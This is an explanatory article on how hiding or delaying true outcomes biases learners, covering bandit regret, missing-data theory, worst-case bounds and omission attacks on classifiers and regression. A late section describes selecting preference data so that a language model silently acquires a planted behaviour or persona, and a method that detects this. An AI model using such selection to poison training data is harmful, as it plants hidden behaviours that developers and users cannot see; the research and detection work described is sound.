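# How selective and delayed reporting of outcomes biases what a learner learns

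## How can true reports teach a learner something false?

People and machines learn much of what they know about their options by trying them and seeing what happens. Doctors judge a treatment by how their patients fare, and an online shop judges an advertisement by how many visitors click on it. A *learner* is any person or system that updates its estimates from results, and an *outcome* is the true result of an action or a case, such as a reward, a label or a test result. Learners rarely observe every outcome themselves. Usually a *reporter*, which is another person or a process, determines which outcomes reach them and when. The reporter may be a journal editor, or a questionnaire that the sickest patients never send back.

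A reporter can mislead a learner without saying anything false. It can report some outcomes and hide others, which is called *selective revelation*, or it can report some later than others. Either can lead the learner to prefer the worse of two actions.

### The bandit problem

The simplest mathematical model of learning from outcomes is the *bandit problem*, which William Thompson introduced in 1933 with medical trials in mind. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", old slang for a slot machine. A learner chooses repeatedly among several options, each of which gives a random reward with an average the learner does not know. After each choice, it sees only the reward of the option it chose. It therefore has to divide its choices between options it knows little about and the one that has done best so far.

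An option's *gap* is the best option's average reward minus its own. *Regret* is the total reward a learner loses by not always choosing the best option, so each choice of an inferior option adds that option's gap to the regret. If one treatment cures 60% of patients and another cures 50%, the weaker treatment's gap is 0.1, and a doctor who gives it to 1,000 people can expect a regret of 100 cures. A competent learner chooses inferior options less and less often, so its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Linear regret, which grows in proportion to the number of rounds, is a sign that the learner has stopped improving.

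In the textbook version, the learner sees each reward at once. *Multi-armed Bandits with Missing Outcome* (Mahrooghi, Moradi and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, every choice produces a reward Y and an indicator R, which equals 1 if the learner observes the reward and 0 if it does not. The chance that R equals 1 is the *revelation probability*, which statisticians call the propensity.

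### Two treatments and one formula

Suppose treatment A succeeds 60% of the time and treatment B 50%. A reporter shows every outcome except half of A's successes. These are the expected counts if 1,000 patients receive each treatment:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes that occur | 600 | 500 |
| Failures that occur | 400 | 500 |
| Successes the learner sees | 300 | 500 |
| Failures the learner sees | 400 | 500 |
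| True success rate | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Success rate among the outcomes seen | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The last row shows the *naive average*, which is the mean of the revealed outcomes, calculated as if nothing were hidden. For A it is 300/700, or about 0.43, even though all 700 reports are accurate. A is the better treatment but now looks worse than B, so a learner that trusts the naive average will settle on B and lose, on average, 0.1 successes per further patient.

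The size of the distortion follows from a short calculation. Let E stand for the average over all cases, seen and unseen. The product RY equals the outcome when the learner sees it and zero otherwise, so over many cases the naive average settles at E[RY]/E[R]: total visible reward divided by the number of visible cases. Subtracting the true mean gives

naive average − true mean = E[RY]/E[R] − E[Y] = (E[RY] − E[R]E[Y])/E[R] = Cov(R,Y)/E[R].

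The covariance, Cov(R,Y), is positive when high outcomes are more likely to be reported than low ones, negative when they are less likely, and zero when R and Y are uncorrelated. For treatment A, E[RY] is 0.3, E[R] is 0.7 and E[Y] is 0.6. The covariance is therefore 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12, and dividing it by E[R] gives an error of −0.17, the difference between the reported mean of 0.43 and the true mean of 0.60. For treatment B, the error is zero because R is always 1 and so has no covariance with Y.

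Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, states this identity for finite populations and calls it a "trivial variation" of one that Hartley and Ross used in 1954. The identity follows from algebra alone, so it holds however the reporter chooses what to report. It requires only that the recorded values be true. When the averages run over an actual finite set of cases, it gives the exact error in that set.

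### Why more reports of the same kind do not help

The formula does not depend on the number of reports, so treating more patients reduces the random scatter around the naive average but leaves its centre at 0.43. With 10 patients, a learner would see about seven outcomes for treatment A, and the usual 95% confidence interval would run very roughly from 0.06 to 0.80, which contains the true value. With 1,000 patients the interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.47, and with 100,000 from about 0.425 to 0.432, so the learner becomes more certain of a wrong number. Measured by average squared error, an estimate from an unlimited supply of these selected reports is about as accurate as one from eight outcomes drawn at random.

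Meng rewrites the identity to isolate the part of the error that more data can change. If f is the share of the population that the learner sees, the error equals the correlation between R and Y, times √((1 − f)/f), times the standard deviation of Y. Seeing a larger share of the outcomes therefore reduces the error, which is zero when f is 1, but collecting more cases at the same share does not.

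Even a tiny correlation makes an estimate much less accurate when the population is large and f is small. From a survey before the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between reporting a voting preference and intending to vote for Donald Trump. At that level, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would estimate Trump's share no better than a random sample of about 400. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the exercise on a 60,000-person survey from 2024. The 4,222 respondents in Texas carried as much information about Trump's vote as at most 19 people drawn at random, and the 88 in Wyoming as much as 17, so nearly fifty times as many interviews added almost no information. These figures describe the answers before the survey organisation weighted them. Weights based on the election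 result removed the bias, but they aren't available before the vote.

### Three kinds of missing outcome

Whether hidden outcomes mislead a learner depends on why they are hidden. The usual classification of these reasons goes back to *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), in which Rubin asked when an analyst can ignore the process that makes data go missing. The introductory text *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates the classification with a weighing scale.

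- Outcomes are *missing completely at random* when every case has the same revelation probability. The scale's batteries run out, and some weights go unrecorded by bad luck.
- Outcomes are *missing at random* when the revelation probability depends only on things the learner can see. The scale fails more often on soft surfaces than on hard ones, and the learner knows which surface each object stood on.
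- Outcomes are *missing not at random* when the revelation probability depends also on the hidden outcome itself or on other unseen facts. The scale fails more often under heavy objects.

When outcomes are missing completely at random, the covariance between outcome and reporting is zero on average, and the learner loses only precision. Treatment A's outcomes in the example are missing not at random, because success itself lowers the chance of a report. Incomes in a survey are also missing not at random if, as Mahrooghi and colleagues suggest, people with very high or very low earnings prefer not to state them.

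Outcomes that are "missing at random" can still bias the naive average, despite the harmless-sounding name. Suppose a treatment cures 80% of younger patients and 40% of older ones, with equal numbers of each, so that the true rate is 60%. Older patients always return the questionnaire and younger ones return it half the time, whether cured or not. The naive average is then 53%. A learner who knows the patients' ages can recover the 60% by averaging within each group first. Mahrooghi and colleagues prove that any method that ignores the visible variable will have linear regret in some problem of this kind. In their simulations with ten options, the standard *upper confidence bound* rule, which picks whichever option has the highest plausible average, had nearly linear regret even though the learner saw at least 80% of outcomes in every group.

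Statisticians also disagree somewhat about what "missing at random" means. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that Rubin's condition concerned only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, whereas most later authors require it to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. They trace one published dispute to this difference, in which two statisticians disagreed about whether the same complete dataset was missing at random. The stronger condition is the natural one for a learner who faces the same reporter round after round, and Mahrooghi and colleagues use it.

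A learner cannot tell from the visible data which kind it faces. A doctor who gave treatment A to 1,000 patients and heard about 700 knows that 300 results are missing. The 700 reports would look the same whether those 300 were all successes, as in the example, or all failures. *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (Han, 2026) formalizes this with a family of problems that differ only in rewards the learner never sees, and shows that no learner can avoid linear regret on all of them.

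### Late outcomes and censored ones

A delayed outcome is hidden until it arrives. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) models this by giving each choice's reward a random delay, measured in rounds. The delay can be infinite, which means the reward never arrives. If we set R to 1 for the outcomes that have arrived so far, the covariance identity gives the error of the learner's average at any moment.

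If the length of the delay is unrelated to the result, the early reports are a fair sample. Under *outcome-dependent delay*, good and bad results take different amounts of time to arrive, so the early reports can mislead. In online advertising, a click registers immediately, but the absence of a click becomes certain only when the visitor leaves the page, so the first reports make the advertisement look more effective than it is. Lancewicki and colleagues note that the bias can run in opposite directions for different options, enough to make the best option look worse than an inferior one.

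An outcome is *censored* when the learner knows only that it has not been reported yet or that it lies beyond some limit. A shop that sells out of its 50 loaves knows only that demand was at least 50. *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring* (2026) proves that a learner who treats the uncensored days as representative of all days will underestimate average demand. If the learner then uses that estimate to set the next day's limit, the limit drifts downwards even if it starts out correct.

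### Hiding is different from falsifying

Most research on attacks against bandit learners concerns false data. The survey of earlier work in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) covers attackers who change the reward the learner receives, the description of its situation, or the action it selects. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025), the attacker cannot alter genuine records but can add invented ones. Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, study invented records planted before the learner starts, much as a seller might plant fake reviews.

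If a reporter hides some outcomes and alters some of those it shows, the error of the naive average is Cov(R,Y)/E[R], which comes from the hiding, plus the average falsification among the visible reports. Checking reports against the facts can reduce the second term to zero but doesn't change the first. Hiding can make a good treatment look bad by withholding its successes, but unlike falsification, it can't show a success that never happened. Zeng and colleagues find that when the option an attacker wants to promote has rewards near the bottom of the scale, an attack that uses little manipulation against an upper-confidence-bound learner must devote a non-negligible share of it to favorable reports about that option. An attacker limited to true outcomes may have no such reports to publish.

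### Who or what does the selecting

The tobacco industry is the classic example of an adversary that misleads by choosing which results to share. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes how American cigarette manufacturers responded to evidence linking smoking and cancer in the early 1950s. In 1954 their new research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that stressed favourable research, much of which the industry had not paid for. The companies also funded their own studies and published the ones that suited them.

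To isolate the effect of selection, Weatherall and colleagues simulated scientists who compare an established treatment that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often. The scientists run trials of whichever treatment they favour and share the results. Policy makers, who start out sceptical of the new treatment, update by Bayes' rule on results from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes along genuine results but only those that favour the old treatment. In many runs, the scientists became almost certain that the new treatment was better, while the policy makers became almost certain that the old one was. The propagandist always had results to pass along because small trials of a slightly better treatment often go the wrong way. If the new treatment works 55% of the time, about a quarter of ten-patient trials will show more failures than successes.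 Two of the model's assumptions help the propagandist: policy makers can count the same result twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist, and they never consider why the propagandist reports only results that favour the old treatment. Policy makers were harder to deceive when they listened to more of the scientists directly.

An overseer may deliberately withhold outcomes without meaning to deceive, as when a teacher withholds an answer so that the pupil will keep working. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, discusses a related problem called incentivised exploration. One question there is how much information to reveal to people who would otherwise keep choosing whatever looks best to them.

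Most selective reporting is probably not meant to mislead. Patients with severe side effects drop out of trials, and readers who dislike a recommended article leave without rating it. Han gives the example of a verification service that confirms right and wrong predictions at different speeds and leaves some unconfirmed. Weatherall and colleagues found that even journalists trying to be fair to both sides of a scientific controversy can affect public belief the way a propagandist does.

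The same R and Y produce the same error whatever the motive, because the covariance identity has no term for it. But motive affects what the learner can do about the error. An unplanned process often stays stable enough to measure. Chooi, for example, applied the correlation from the 2016 election to the raw 2024 answers and cut the typical error in Trump's state vote shares from 13 percentage points to 5, but warned that the correlation might shift in future elections. An adversary who hears of such a correction has good reason to change the pattern. A well-meaning overseer can publish the revelation probabilities, and if none of them is zero, the learner can weight each visible outcome by the inverse of its chance of being seen.

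## How far can hiding outcomes move what is learned?

In the example above, the reporter hid half of treatment A's successes, which lowered its apparent success rate from 60% to 43%. No other way of hiding the same number of A's results could have lowered it further. A reporter who hid 19% of A's results could not have made A look worse than B. Both limits follow from a standard sampling technique.

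### Making one set of odds look like another

Statisticians use *rejection sampling* to turn draws from one probability distribution into draws from another, by keeping some and discarding the rest. A reporter can do the same with true outcomes. Let p(y) be the true probability of outcome y, and q(y) the probability that the reporter wants the learner to infer. The reporter reveals each y with probability c·q(y)/p(y), where the constant c is small enough that the result never exceeds 1. The chance that y both occurs and reaches the learner is then

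p(y) × c·q(y)/p(y) = c·q(y).

Summed over all outcomes, this equals c, so the reporter shows a fraction c of the outcomes. Among those shown, y has frequency c·q(y)/c = q(y). Every report is true, yet no test that uses only the visible outcomes can distinguish them from an honest sample of q.

Suppose treatment A succeeds 60% of the time and the reporter wants it to appear to succeed half the time. The ratio of reported to true frequency, q/p, is 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, for a success and 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, for a failure, so c, the share of all outcomes shown, can be at most 1/1.25 = 0.8. To reach that maximum, the reporter shows every failure and two-thirds of the successes. From 1,000 patients, the learner sees 400 successes and 400 failures.

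The requirement that no revelation probability exceed 1 also limits the attack. Suppose the reporter shows a fraction r of outcomes. Any rule that reveals y with probability s(y) changes its frequency from the true p(y) to a visible p(y)s(y)/r. Since s(y) is at most 1, the reporter can produce a visible distribution q only if q(y) ≤ p(y)/r at every y. A reporter who shows half of the outcomes can therefore at most double the apparent frequency of any one of them. Ma, Verchand and colleagues (2024), in *Estimation beyond Missing (Completely) at Random*, prove a general version that also covers outcomes on a continuous scale.

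### The reachable range

When outcomes are either successes or failures, the limit becomes a simple range. Let m be the true success rate and h the fraction of results that the reporter hides. The visible rate is lowest if the reporter hides only successes, which leaves m − h successes in a visible fraction of 1 − h. It is highest if the reporter hides only failures, which leaves all m. Hence

(m − h)/(1 − h) ≤ visible success rate ≤ m/(1 − h),

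cut off at 0 and 1 when the successes or failures run out. For treatment A with h = 0.3, the range runs from 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 to 0.6/0.7 = 0.86. The table gives the range for other hidden shares, next to what the reporter could achieve by falsifying the same share of results.

| Share of A's results affected | Visible success rate, hiding only | Visible success rate, falsifying |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.56 to 0.67 | 0.50 to 0.70 |
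| 20% | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.40 to 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.43 to 0.86 | 0.30 to 0.90 |
| 40% | 0.33 to 1.00 | 0.20 to 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.00 to 1.00 | 0.00 to 1.00 |

To make A's visible success rate equal B's, a reporter who hides only A's results has to hide 20% of them, all successes. A reporter who hides only B's results has to hide only a sixth of them, all failures, which leaves 500 successes among 833 visible cases, a rate of 60%. If the reporter hides the same share h of both treatments' results, the two visible rates have the same denominator and are equal when m_A − h = m_B. The break-even share is then the gap between the treatments' success rates, here 10%. Two treatments whose success rates differ by one percentage point would swap ranks if the reporter hid slightly more than 1% of each one's results.

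In practice, too, a few missing votes can change a close ranking. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model converts the votes into a score for each language model. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change the leader. They estimated how much each vote contributed to the difference between two scores, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores exactly. In a historical dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two was enough to swap the top two models, both now outdated versions of GPT-4. In both votes, the second-placed model had lost to a model ranked below 40th. On MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, swapping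 the top two required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Nobody had withheld any of these votes, but the exercise measures how few a reporter would need to hide if it could inspect every vote first.

For outcomes measured on a scale, such as income or survival time, Meng's version of the covariance identity limits how far hiding some of them can move the average. Because a correlation can't exceed 1, hiding a fraction h moves the average by at most √(h/(1 − h)) standard deviations, which is 0.65 when h is 0.3. The actual limit is often lower. If outcomes follow a normal distribution, hiding the top or bottom 30% moves the average the most, by about half a standard deviation.

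### What the learner can still conclude

A learner who knows how many results are missing can turn the calculation round. Suppose it sees a fraction r of the outcomes, with a success rate of v among them. The hidden fraction h = 1 − r has some unknown success rate u, so the true rate is r·v + h·u. Since u lies somewhere between 0 and 1,

r·v ≤ true success rate ≤ r·v + h.

These are worst-case bounds, often called Manski bounds after the economist Charles Manski. For treatment A, r·v is 0.7 × 0.43 = 0.3, so the true rate lies between 0.3 and 0.6. Treatment B's known rate of 0.5 falls inside that interval, so the learner cannot tell which treatment is better. A's true rate is 0.6, the top of the interval, because the reporter hid only successes.

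The interval stays h wide however many patients there are. Consistent estimation, in which the error vanishes as data accumulate, is generally impossible when outcomes are missing not at random and the analyst makes no further assumptions, according to *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (2026). Only an assumption about how the reporter chooses what to report, or about the outcomes themselves, can narrow the interval.

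This caution can leave the ranking unsettled even when results went missing by accident. If a share h of each treatment's results is missing, the two intervals separate only when the visible success rates differ by more than h/(1 − h). A visible difference of ten percentage points therefore settles the ranking only if fewer than one result in eleven is missing.

The bounds also require that outcomes have known limits, such as 0 and 1, and that the learner knows h. Without known limits, a single hidden outcome, such as a very large income, could move an average by any amount. Without h, a doctor who sees 300 successes and 400 failures, and does not know that another 300 patients existed, has no reason to doubt the 43% success rate.

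### What a signature proves

A digital signature is a code that the source of a record computes from the record's contents and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and any change to the record makes the check fail. If clinics signed every patient's result, a reporter could not alter or invent results but could still leave some out. All 700 visible results for treatment A would pass the check, and so would any other selection from the 1,000, because each signature covers only its own record. To notice an omission, the learner needs a fact about the whole collection, such as a count that the reporter does not control.

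*Deception by Omission* (Koyuncu, Yener and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that exploits this weakness, called *adversarial missingness*. The reporter is a data provider that holds signed records and can hide parts of them but cannot change or add anything. The learner uses what it receives to work out which variables cause which. An auditor with some independent data may check that the learned model roughly matches reality. The reporter wants the learner to miss a real causal link. It first finds the model closest to the truth among those that lack this link, to give the auditor as little as possible to object to. It then hides values by rejection sampling until the visible ones look like draws from this false model. Koyuncu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a learner who assumes that values are missing at random and picks the model that makes the visible data most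 probable will find no model that fits better than the false one.

Signatures make the reporter's task harder. In the table above, the reporter could bring A level with B by falsifying 10% of A's results, but would have to hide 20% to do the same. With large datasets, the advantage of signatures can become much greater or almost disappear, depending on what the reporter can hide.

Ma and colleagues model a reporter who controls some of the records, while the rest suffer only random losses. If the reporter can replace the records it controls with any values, the worst-case error in an estimated average has no limit once it controls half of all records, or a smaller share if random losses are heavy. If the reporter can only hide true values, and the outcomes follow a bell curve, the learner can get arbitrarily close to the truth with enough data, even if the reporter controls nearly all the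 records. But the squared error that hiding causes shrinks very slowly, in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the number of usable records, so a learner with 1,000 needs about a million to halve it. If the learner knows only that the outcomes have a finite variance, the worst-case error never shrinks to zero, however much data there is.

The unfavourable case is linear regression, which predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of several inputs. In *Linear Regression under Missing or Corrupted Coordinates*, Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2025) consider an adversary who inspects the whole dataset and then erases up to a fixed share of the values in each input column. They prove that the smallest error any method can guarantee is the same, up to a constant factor, as if the adversary had replaced those values with false ones without revealing which were changed. The proof pairs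 records produced by two different sets of weights so that the paired records differ in only a few values. Erasing those values makes the two datasets indistinguishable. With 10,000 inputs, erasing 7% of each column prevents any method from guaranteeing an error much smaller than the weights themselves, even with unlimited data and no hidden outcomes.

The two results are compatible because they assume reporters with different powers. In Ma and colleagues' model, every value keeps some chance of appearing, and in their extension to regression, the reporter hides only the outcomes. The adversary in the other paper can ensure that particular input values never appear, and with thousands of inputs it can remove a value from nearly every record. A signature scheme therefore protects a learner much less when the reporter can hide individual fields of a record. Whether the reporter can do this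 depends on how the source signs. If one signature covers a whole record, the reporter can hide a value only by dropping the entire record, but if each field has its own signature, the reporter can remove a single value and leave the rest verifiable.

### Hiding single values to make a cause look irrelevant

Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Data Gap*, extended adversarial missingness to ordinary prediction. They considered three common ways of dealing with gaps:

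- *Complete-case analysis* discards every record that has one.
- *Mean imputation* fills the gap with the average of the visible values.
- *Regression imputation* predicts the missing value from the rest of the record.

In the simplest example, a learner uses two coordinates, x and y, to sort points into two classes. Both coordinates matter, and the learner classifies 83.6% of points correctly. The reporter then hides the x-coordinate of 8.4% of the points, and the learner fills the gaps by mean imputation. Accuracy barely drops, to 83.1%, but x now appears irrelevant. The p-value for its coefficient is 0.688, so if x had no effect, a coefficient at least this far from zero would turn up about 69% of the time. Analysts usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they treat a variable as relevant.

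Trying every set of values to hide would take far too long, so Koyuncu and colleagues turned the search into a two-level optimisation. The reporter first fits a target model to the full data with the chosen variable left out, which gives the most accurate model in which that variable has no effect. A small neural network then assigns each record a probability that the variable will be hidden, based on all the record's values, including the outcome. The inner level computes the model the learner would fit under those probabilities. For complete-case analysis, this means weighting each record by the probability that its value stays visible. The outer level adjusts the network to bring the learner's model closer to the target, with a penalty for each value hidden, and the two levels alternate until the result settles. The method assumes that the reporter has all the data and knows how the learner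 will handle the missing values.

They tested it on four public datasets, choosing in each a variable that was clearly significant in the complete data. The table shows what share of that variable's values the reporter hid, and the average p-value afterwards, when the attack was designed for the learner's method. They did not apply two of the attacks to the diabetes data because the variable there takes only two values.

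| Dataset and target variable | Complete-case analysis | Mean imputation | Regression imputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices: local income | 40.2% hidden, p = 0.10 | 18.1% hidden, p = 0.79 | 41.1% hidden, p = 0.56 |
| Wine quality: alcohol | 14.9% hidden, p = 0.64 | 5.5% hidden, p = 0.81 | 15.3% hidden, p = 0.56 |
| German credit risk: instalment rate | 9.2% hidden, p = 0.79 | 4.5% hidden, p = 0.87 | 9.0% hidden, p = 0.81 |
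| Diabetes progression: sex | 12.5% hidden, p = 0.83 | not applied | not applied |

Every attack in the table succeeded, whereas hiding the same share of values at random never made the variable insignificant. Mean imputation was the easiest method to exploit. Attacks designed for mean imputation mostly failed against learners who used another method, but those designed for complete-case analysis usually worked against other methods too. MICE, a more elaborate method that fills gaps using a series of regressions with some random variation, resisted the attacks best. Under MICE, income and alcohol stayed significant, but the other two variables did not. Koyuncu and colleagues ran MICE only once per dataset, and they note that pooling several runs, as analysts normally do, could weaken the attack.

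An auditor with a fresh sample would notice the attack on the house-price model, whose normalised squared error rose from 0.42 to about 0.59. Income predicts house prices so well that a model loses accuracy without it. The attacks on the wine and credit-risk models would be harder to notice, since accuracy on fresh data barely changed for wine and fell by about two percentage points for credit risk.

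They tested defences from *data valuation*, which scores each training record by how much it helps on a small set of trusted data and discards the lowest scorers. On the house-price data, KNN-Shapley made income significant again after discarding 30% of the records, but the coefficients remained six to seven times closer to the reporter's target than to their true values. On the wine data, alcohol still had a p-value of about 0.1 after LAVA discarded half the records. Both methods were built to find bad records that an attacker has inserted, but here every reported value was genuine, and deleting more records can't restore what the reporter withheld. KNN-Shapley may have helped because imputation had put made-up values into the dataset for it to find.

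### Leaving out whole records

In *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks*, Barash, Farchi and colleagues (2021) removed entire records from the training data. Unlike a hidden field, a removed record leaves no visible gap, and h has no obvious value. Their attacker wants a classifier to get one future case wrong while performing normally on everything else. The simplest version of the attack finds the training examples most similar to that case and deletes those that don't carry the wrong label the attacker wants the case to get. A slower version uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates candidate sets of deletions and keeps the ones that work best.

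The attacker could delete at most the square root of the number of training records, which was 20 out of 400 in the main experiment on handwritten digits. When it knew the learner's exact method, its best attacks usually succeeded 80% to 100% of the time, though they succeeded in only 58% of trials against one simple classifier on artificial data. Without that knowledge, it succeeded 14% to 25% of the time on small colour photographs, depending on the classifier. On two of the same classifiers, this attack averaged 14.5%, compared with 8.5% for earlier poisoning attacks. Overall accuracy barely changed in any of the experiments.

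Deleting 5% of the data can have such an effect because the reachable range applies separately to each part of a dataset. The hidden fraction h is 0.05 across the whole training set, but it can be close to 1 among the examples that resemble the chosen case, so the attacker can push the apparent frequency of the correct label there almost to zero. Methods that look for suspicious records cannot detect the attack because it only removes records. Barash and colleagues acknowledge, though, that a learner who knows how large the dataset should be may notice the omission. The experiments are also old and used no more than 2,500 training photographs, so they provide little evidence about whether such precise attacks work on today's much larger models.

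### Choosing what a language model trains on

More recent work shows that selection alone can change the general behaviour of a language model. Developers often train these models on *preference data*, in which each example consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer a⁺ and a rejected answer a⁻. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start with an ordinary dataset of this kind and an instruction s that describes the behaviour they want to plant, such as "respond in Spanish". They then give each example the score

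[log P(a⁺ | x, s) − log P(a⁻ | x, s)] − [log P(a⁺ | x) − log P(a⁻ | x)],

where P is the probability that a language model assigns to an answer. The score measures how much the instruction increases the model's leaning towards the preferred answer. They keep the highest-scoring fraction of the dataset, change nothing in it, and train another model on it without the instruction.

Models trained this way replied in a language that appeared nowhere in the data, favoured a particular animal or took on the persona of an evil ruler. The selected examples had the same effect on models with different architectures. According to lecture notes by Syla and Li (2026), also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, the experimenters had removed any examples directly related to the target behaviour. Aden-Ali and colleagues explain that almost every example has some slight statistical association with the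 instruction, positive or negative, and that thousands of slight positive ones add up to a strong effect. When rejection sampling keeps one example in twenty, it can make some kinds of example up to twenty times as common as they were.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) presents a way to detect this, called SALVE, which searches for the instruction that would best account for a dataset. SALVE first optimises a string of numbers that stands in for an instruction, then has the model put it into words, and keeps the sentences that fit the data best. In one test, the dataset contained only number sequences written by a model that had been told to love a certain animal. SALVE identified the animal in 18 of 20 attempts, compared with seven for the best earlier method. It also reliably recovered the instruction behind preference data selected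 by Aden-Ali and colleagues' method.

SALVE does not need the discarded examples, so it is more practical than a comparison with the full dataset. It detects the behaviour that a dataset would teach, and a developer can use it to reject data that would teach something unwanted. However, a complete dataset from people who love cats could produce the same result as a selected one. The developer would still need some outside knowledge of the full collection to tell whether anyone had left examples out.

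## When does delay bias a learner, and when does it only slow it down?

Delay only slows the learner down if its length is unrelated to the result. But when good and bad results arrive at different speeds, the early averages are wrong. The error shrinks as the late results come in, but by then the learner may have given up on the better option.

### Delay unrelated to the outcome

Even a delay that doesn't bias the learner causes regret, because the learner has to keep choosing while it waits. The amount depends on how it chooses. The upper-confidence-bound rule scores each option by its average so far plus a margin that shrinks as reports come in. Until a new report arrives, no score changes, so the rule keeps choosing the same option.

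Lancewicki and colleagues construct a case in which this causes a lot of regret. The best option always gives a reward of 1, while each of the others gives 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and every report takes d rounds. After one try of each option, about half of the inferior ones have the same perfect record as the best. If the rule breaks ties in their favor, it picks one of them and stays with it for d rounds, until a second report shrinks its margin. Then it moves to the next and does the same. With K options, the delay can therefore add regret in proportion to K × d.

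*Successive elimination* avoids this by trying all the remaining options in turn. It puts a confidence interval around each option's average and drops an option when the top of its interval falls below the bottom of another's. With K options and a delay of d rounds, it needs about Km + d rounds to collect m reports on each option, because the learner waits for reports on all the options at once. The upper-confidence-bound rule might need K(m + d). For 20 options, 100 reports on each and a delay of 500 rounds, that is 2,500 rounds for successive elimination and 12,000 for the upper-confidence-bound rule. In simulations with 20 options, the upper-confidence-bound rule did better when there was no delay, but successive elimination did better once the delay reached around 200 rounds.

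Real delays vary, and some reports never come. Let d(q) be the number of rounds within which a share q of an option's outcomes arrive, which is called the q-quantile of the delay. If delays are independent of rewards, Lancewicki and colleagues prove that the regret of successive elimination over T rounds is at most

Σ 325 ln T/(q × gap) + 4 × (the largest d(q) of any option),

where the sum runs over the inferior options. The bound holds for every q at once, so the best choice of q counts. Without the q, the sum is the usual cost of exploration, up to a constant. Suppose 60% of patients report within 30 rounds and the rest never do. Setting q to 0.6 multiplies the exploration term by about 1.7 and adds 120. Earlier bounds grew with the mean delay, which is infinite here. The learner can ignore the missing 40% because the 60% it sees are just as representative.

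No learner can do much better, because if no outcomes arrive for the first d rounds, the learner cannot tell the options apart during that time. Under at least one ordering of the options, it then loses the average gap in each of those rounds.

Outcomes may also be reported less often for some options than for others. Successive elimination tries all options equally often, so it learns slowly about an option with few reports. A phased version keeps trying such an option until it has enough reports to compare it with the rest. These extra tries lose no reward if that option is the best one. When Lancewicki and colleagues simulated ten options and showed the learner only a tenth of the best option's outcomes but every outcome from the others, the phased version earned more reward than the standard one.

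### Early averages that are wrong only for a time

Now suppose that treatment A cures 60% of patients and B cures 50%, as before, but A's successes take 2,000 rounds to report. A's failures and all of B's results arrive at once. The learner alternates between the treatments. After t rounds, with t above 2,000, it has seen 0.2t failures of A and 0.3(t − 2,000) successes, so A's naive average is

0.6(t − 2,000)/(t − 1,200).

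| Rounds so far | Times A was tried | A's successes still to come | A's naive average | B's naive average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 300 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 4,000 | 2,000 | 600 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 6,000 | 3,000 | 600 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 600 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 600 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The number of successes still to come stops growing at 600, because only choices from the last 2,000 rounds can be pending. As the learner keeps trying A, those 600 become a smaller share of A's record, and the bias disappears. The same happens with any delay that has an upper limit.

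Successive elimination drops A before its average can catch up with B's. With a horizon of 100,000 rounds, the version that Lancewicki and colleagues analyse uses intervals of ±√(2 ln T/n) around an average of n reports. If results match their expected frequencies, it drops A at about round 1,230, after about 245 reported failures and no reported successes. A's 368 pending successes all arrive over the next 2,000 rounds, bringing its recorded success rate to 60%, but the procedure never readmits an option. It uses B for the remaining 98,800 rounds and loses about 9,900 cures. Keeping both treatments in use from round 1,230 to round 6,000, when A's average draws level, would have lost only about 240 cures.

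The same feature that makes successive elimination robust to harmless delay makes it fragile when the delay depends on the outcome. Lancewicki and colleagues found this in a simulation with three options and 60,000 rounds, in which the best option's successes and the other options' failures arrived 5,000 rounds late. Successive elimination discarded the best option, so its regret grew linearly. The upper-confidence-bound rule, which never discards an option, favoured the inferior options at first and later switched to the best one, but it never made up the early loss.

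A similar bias can arise even when rewards and delays are independent, if the learner cannot tell a pending outcome from a failure. In *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays*, Manegueu, Vernade and colleagues (2020) study online shops that record a late purchase as a failure until it happens, so the slowest product looks worst for a while. They assume that at most a share m^(−a) of outcomes is still pending after m rounds, where a is known. Their learner adds a second margin to each score to cover purchases that may still come. When a is at least 1/2, its worst-case regret grows roughly like √T, as it would without delay. When a is smaller, no learner can guarantee a regret below T^(1−a)/8, a bound that grows like T^(3/4) for a = 1/4.

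### Filling in the pending outcomes

A learner that knows which outcomes are pending can protect itself without knowing anything about the delays. Suppose it has tried an option m times and received n reports with total reward S, and every reward lies between 0 and 1. Filling each pending reward with 0 gives a lower estimate of the average, and filling it with 1 gives an upper one:

lower = S/m, upper = (S + m − n)/m.

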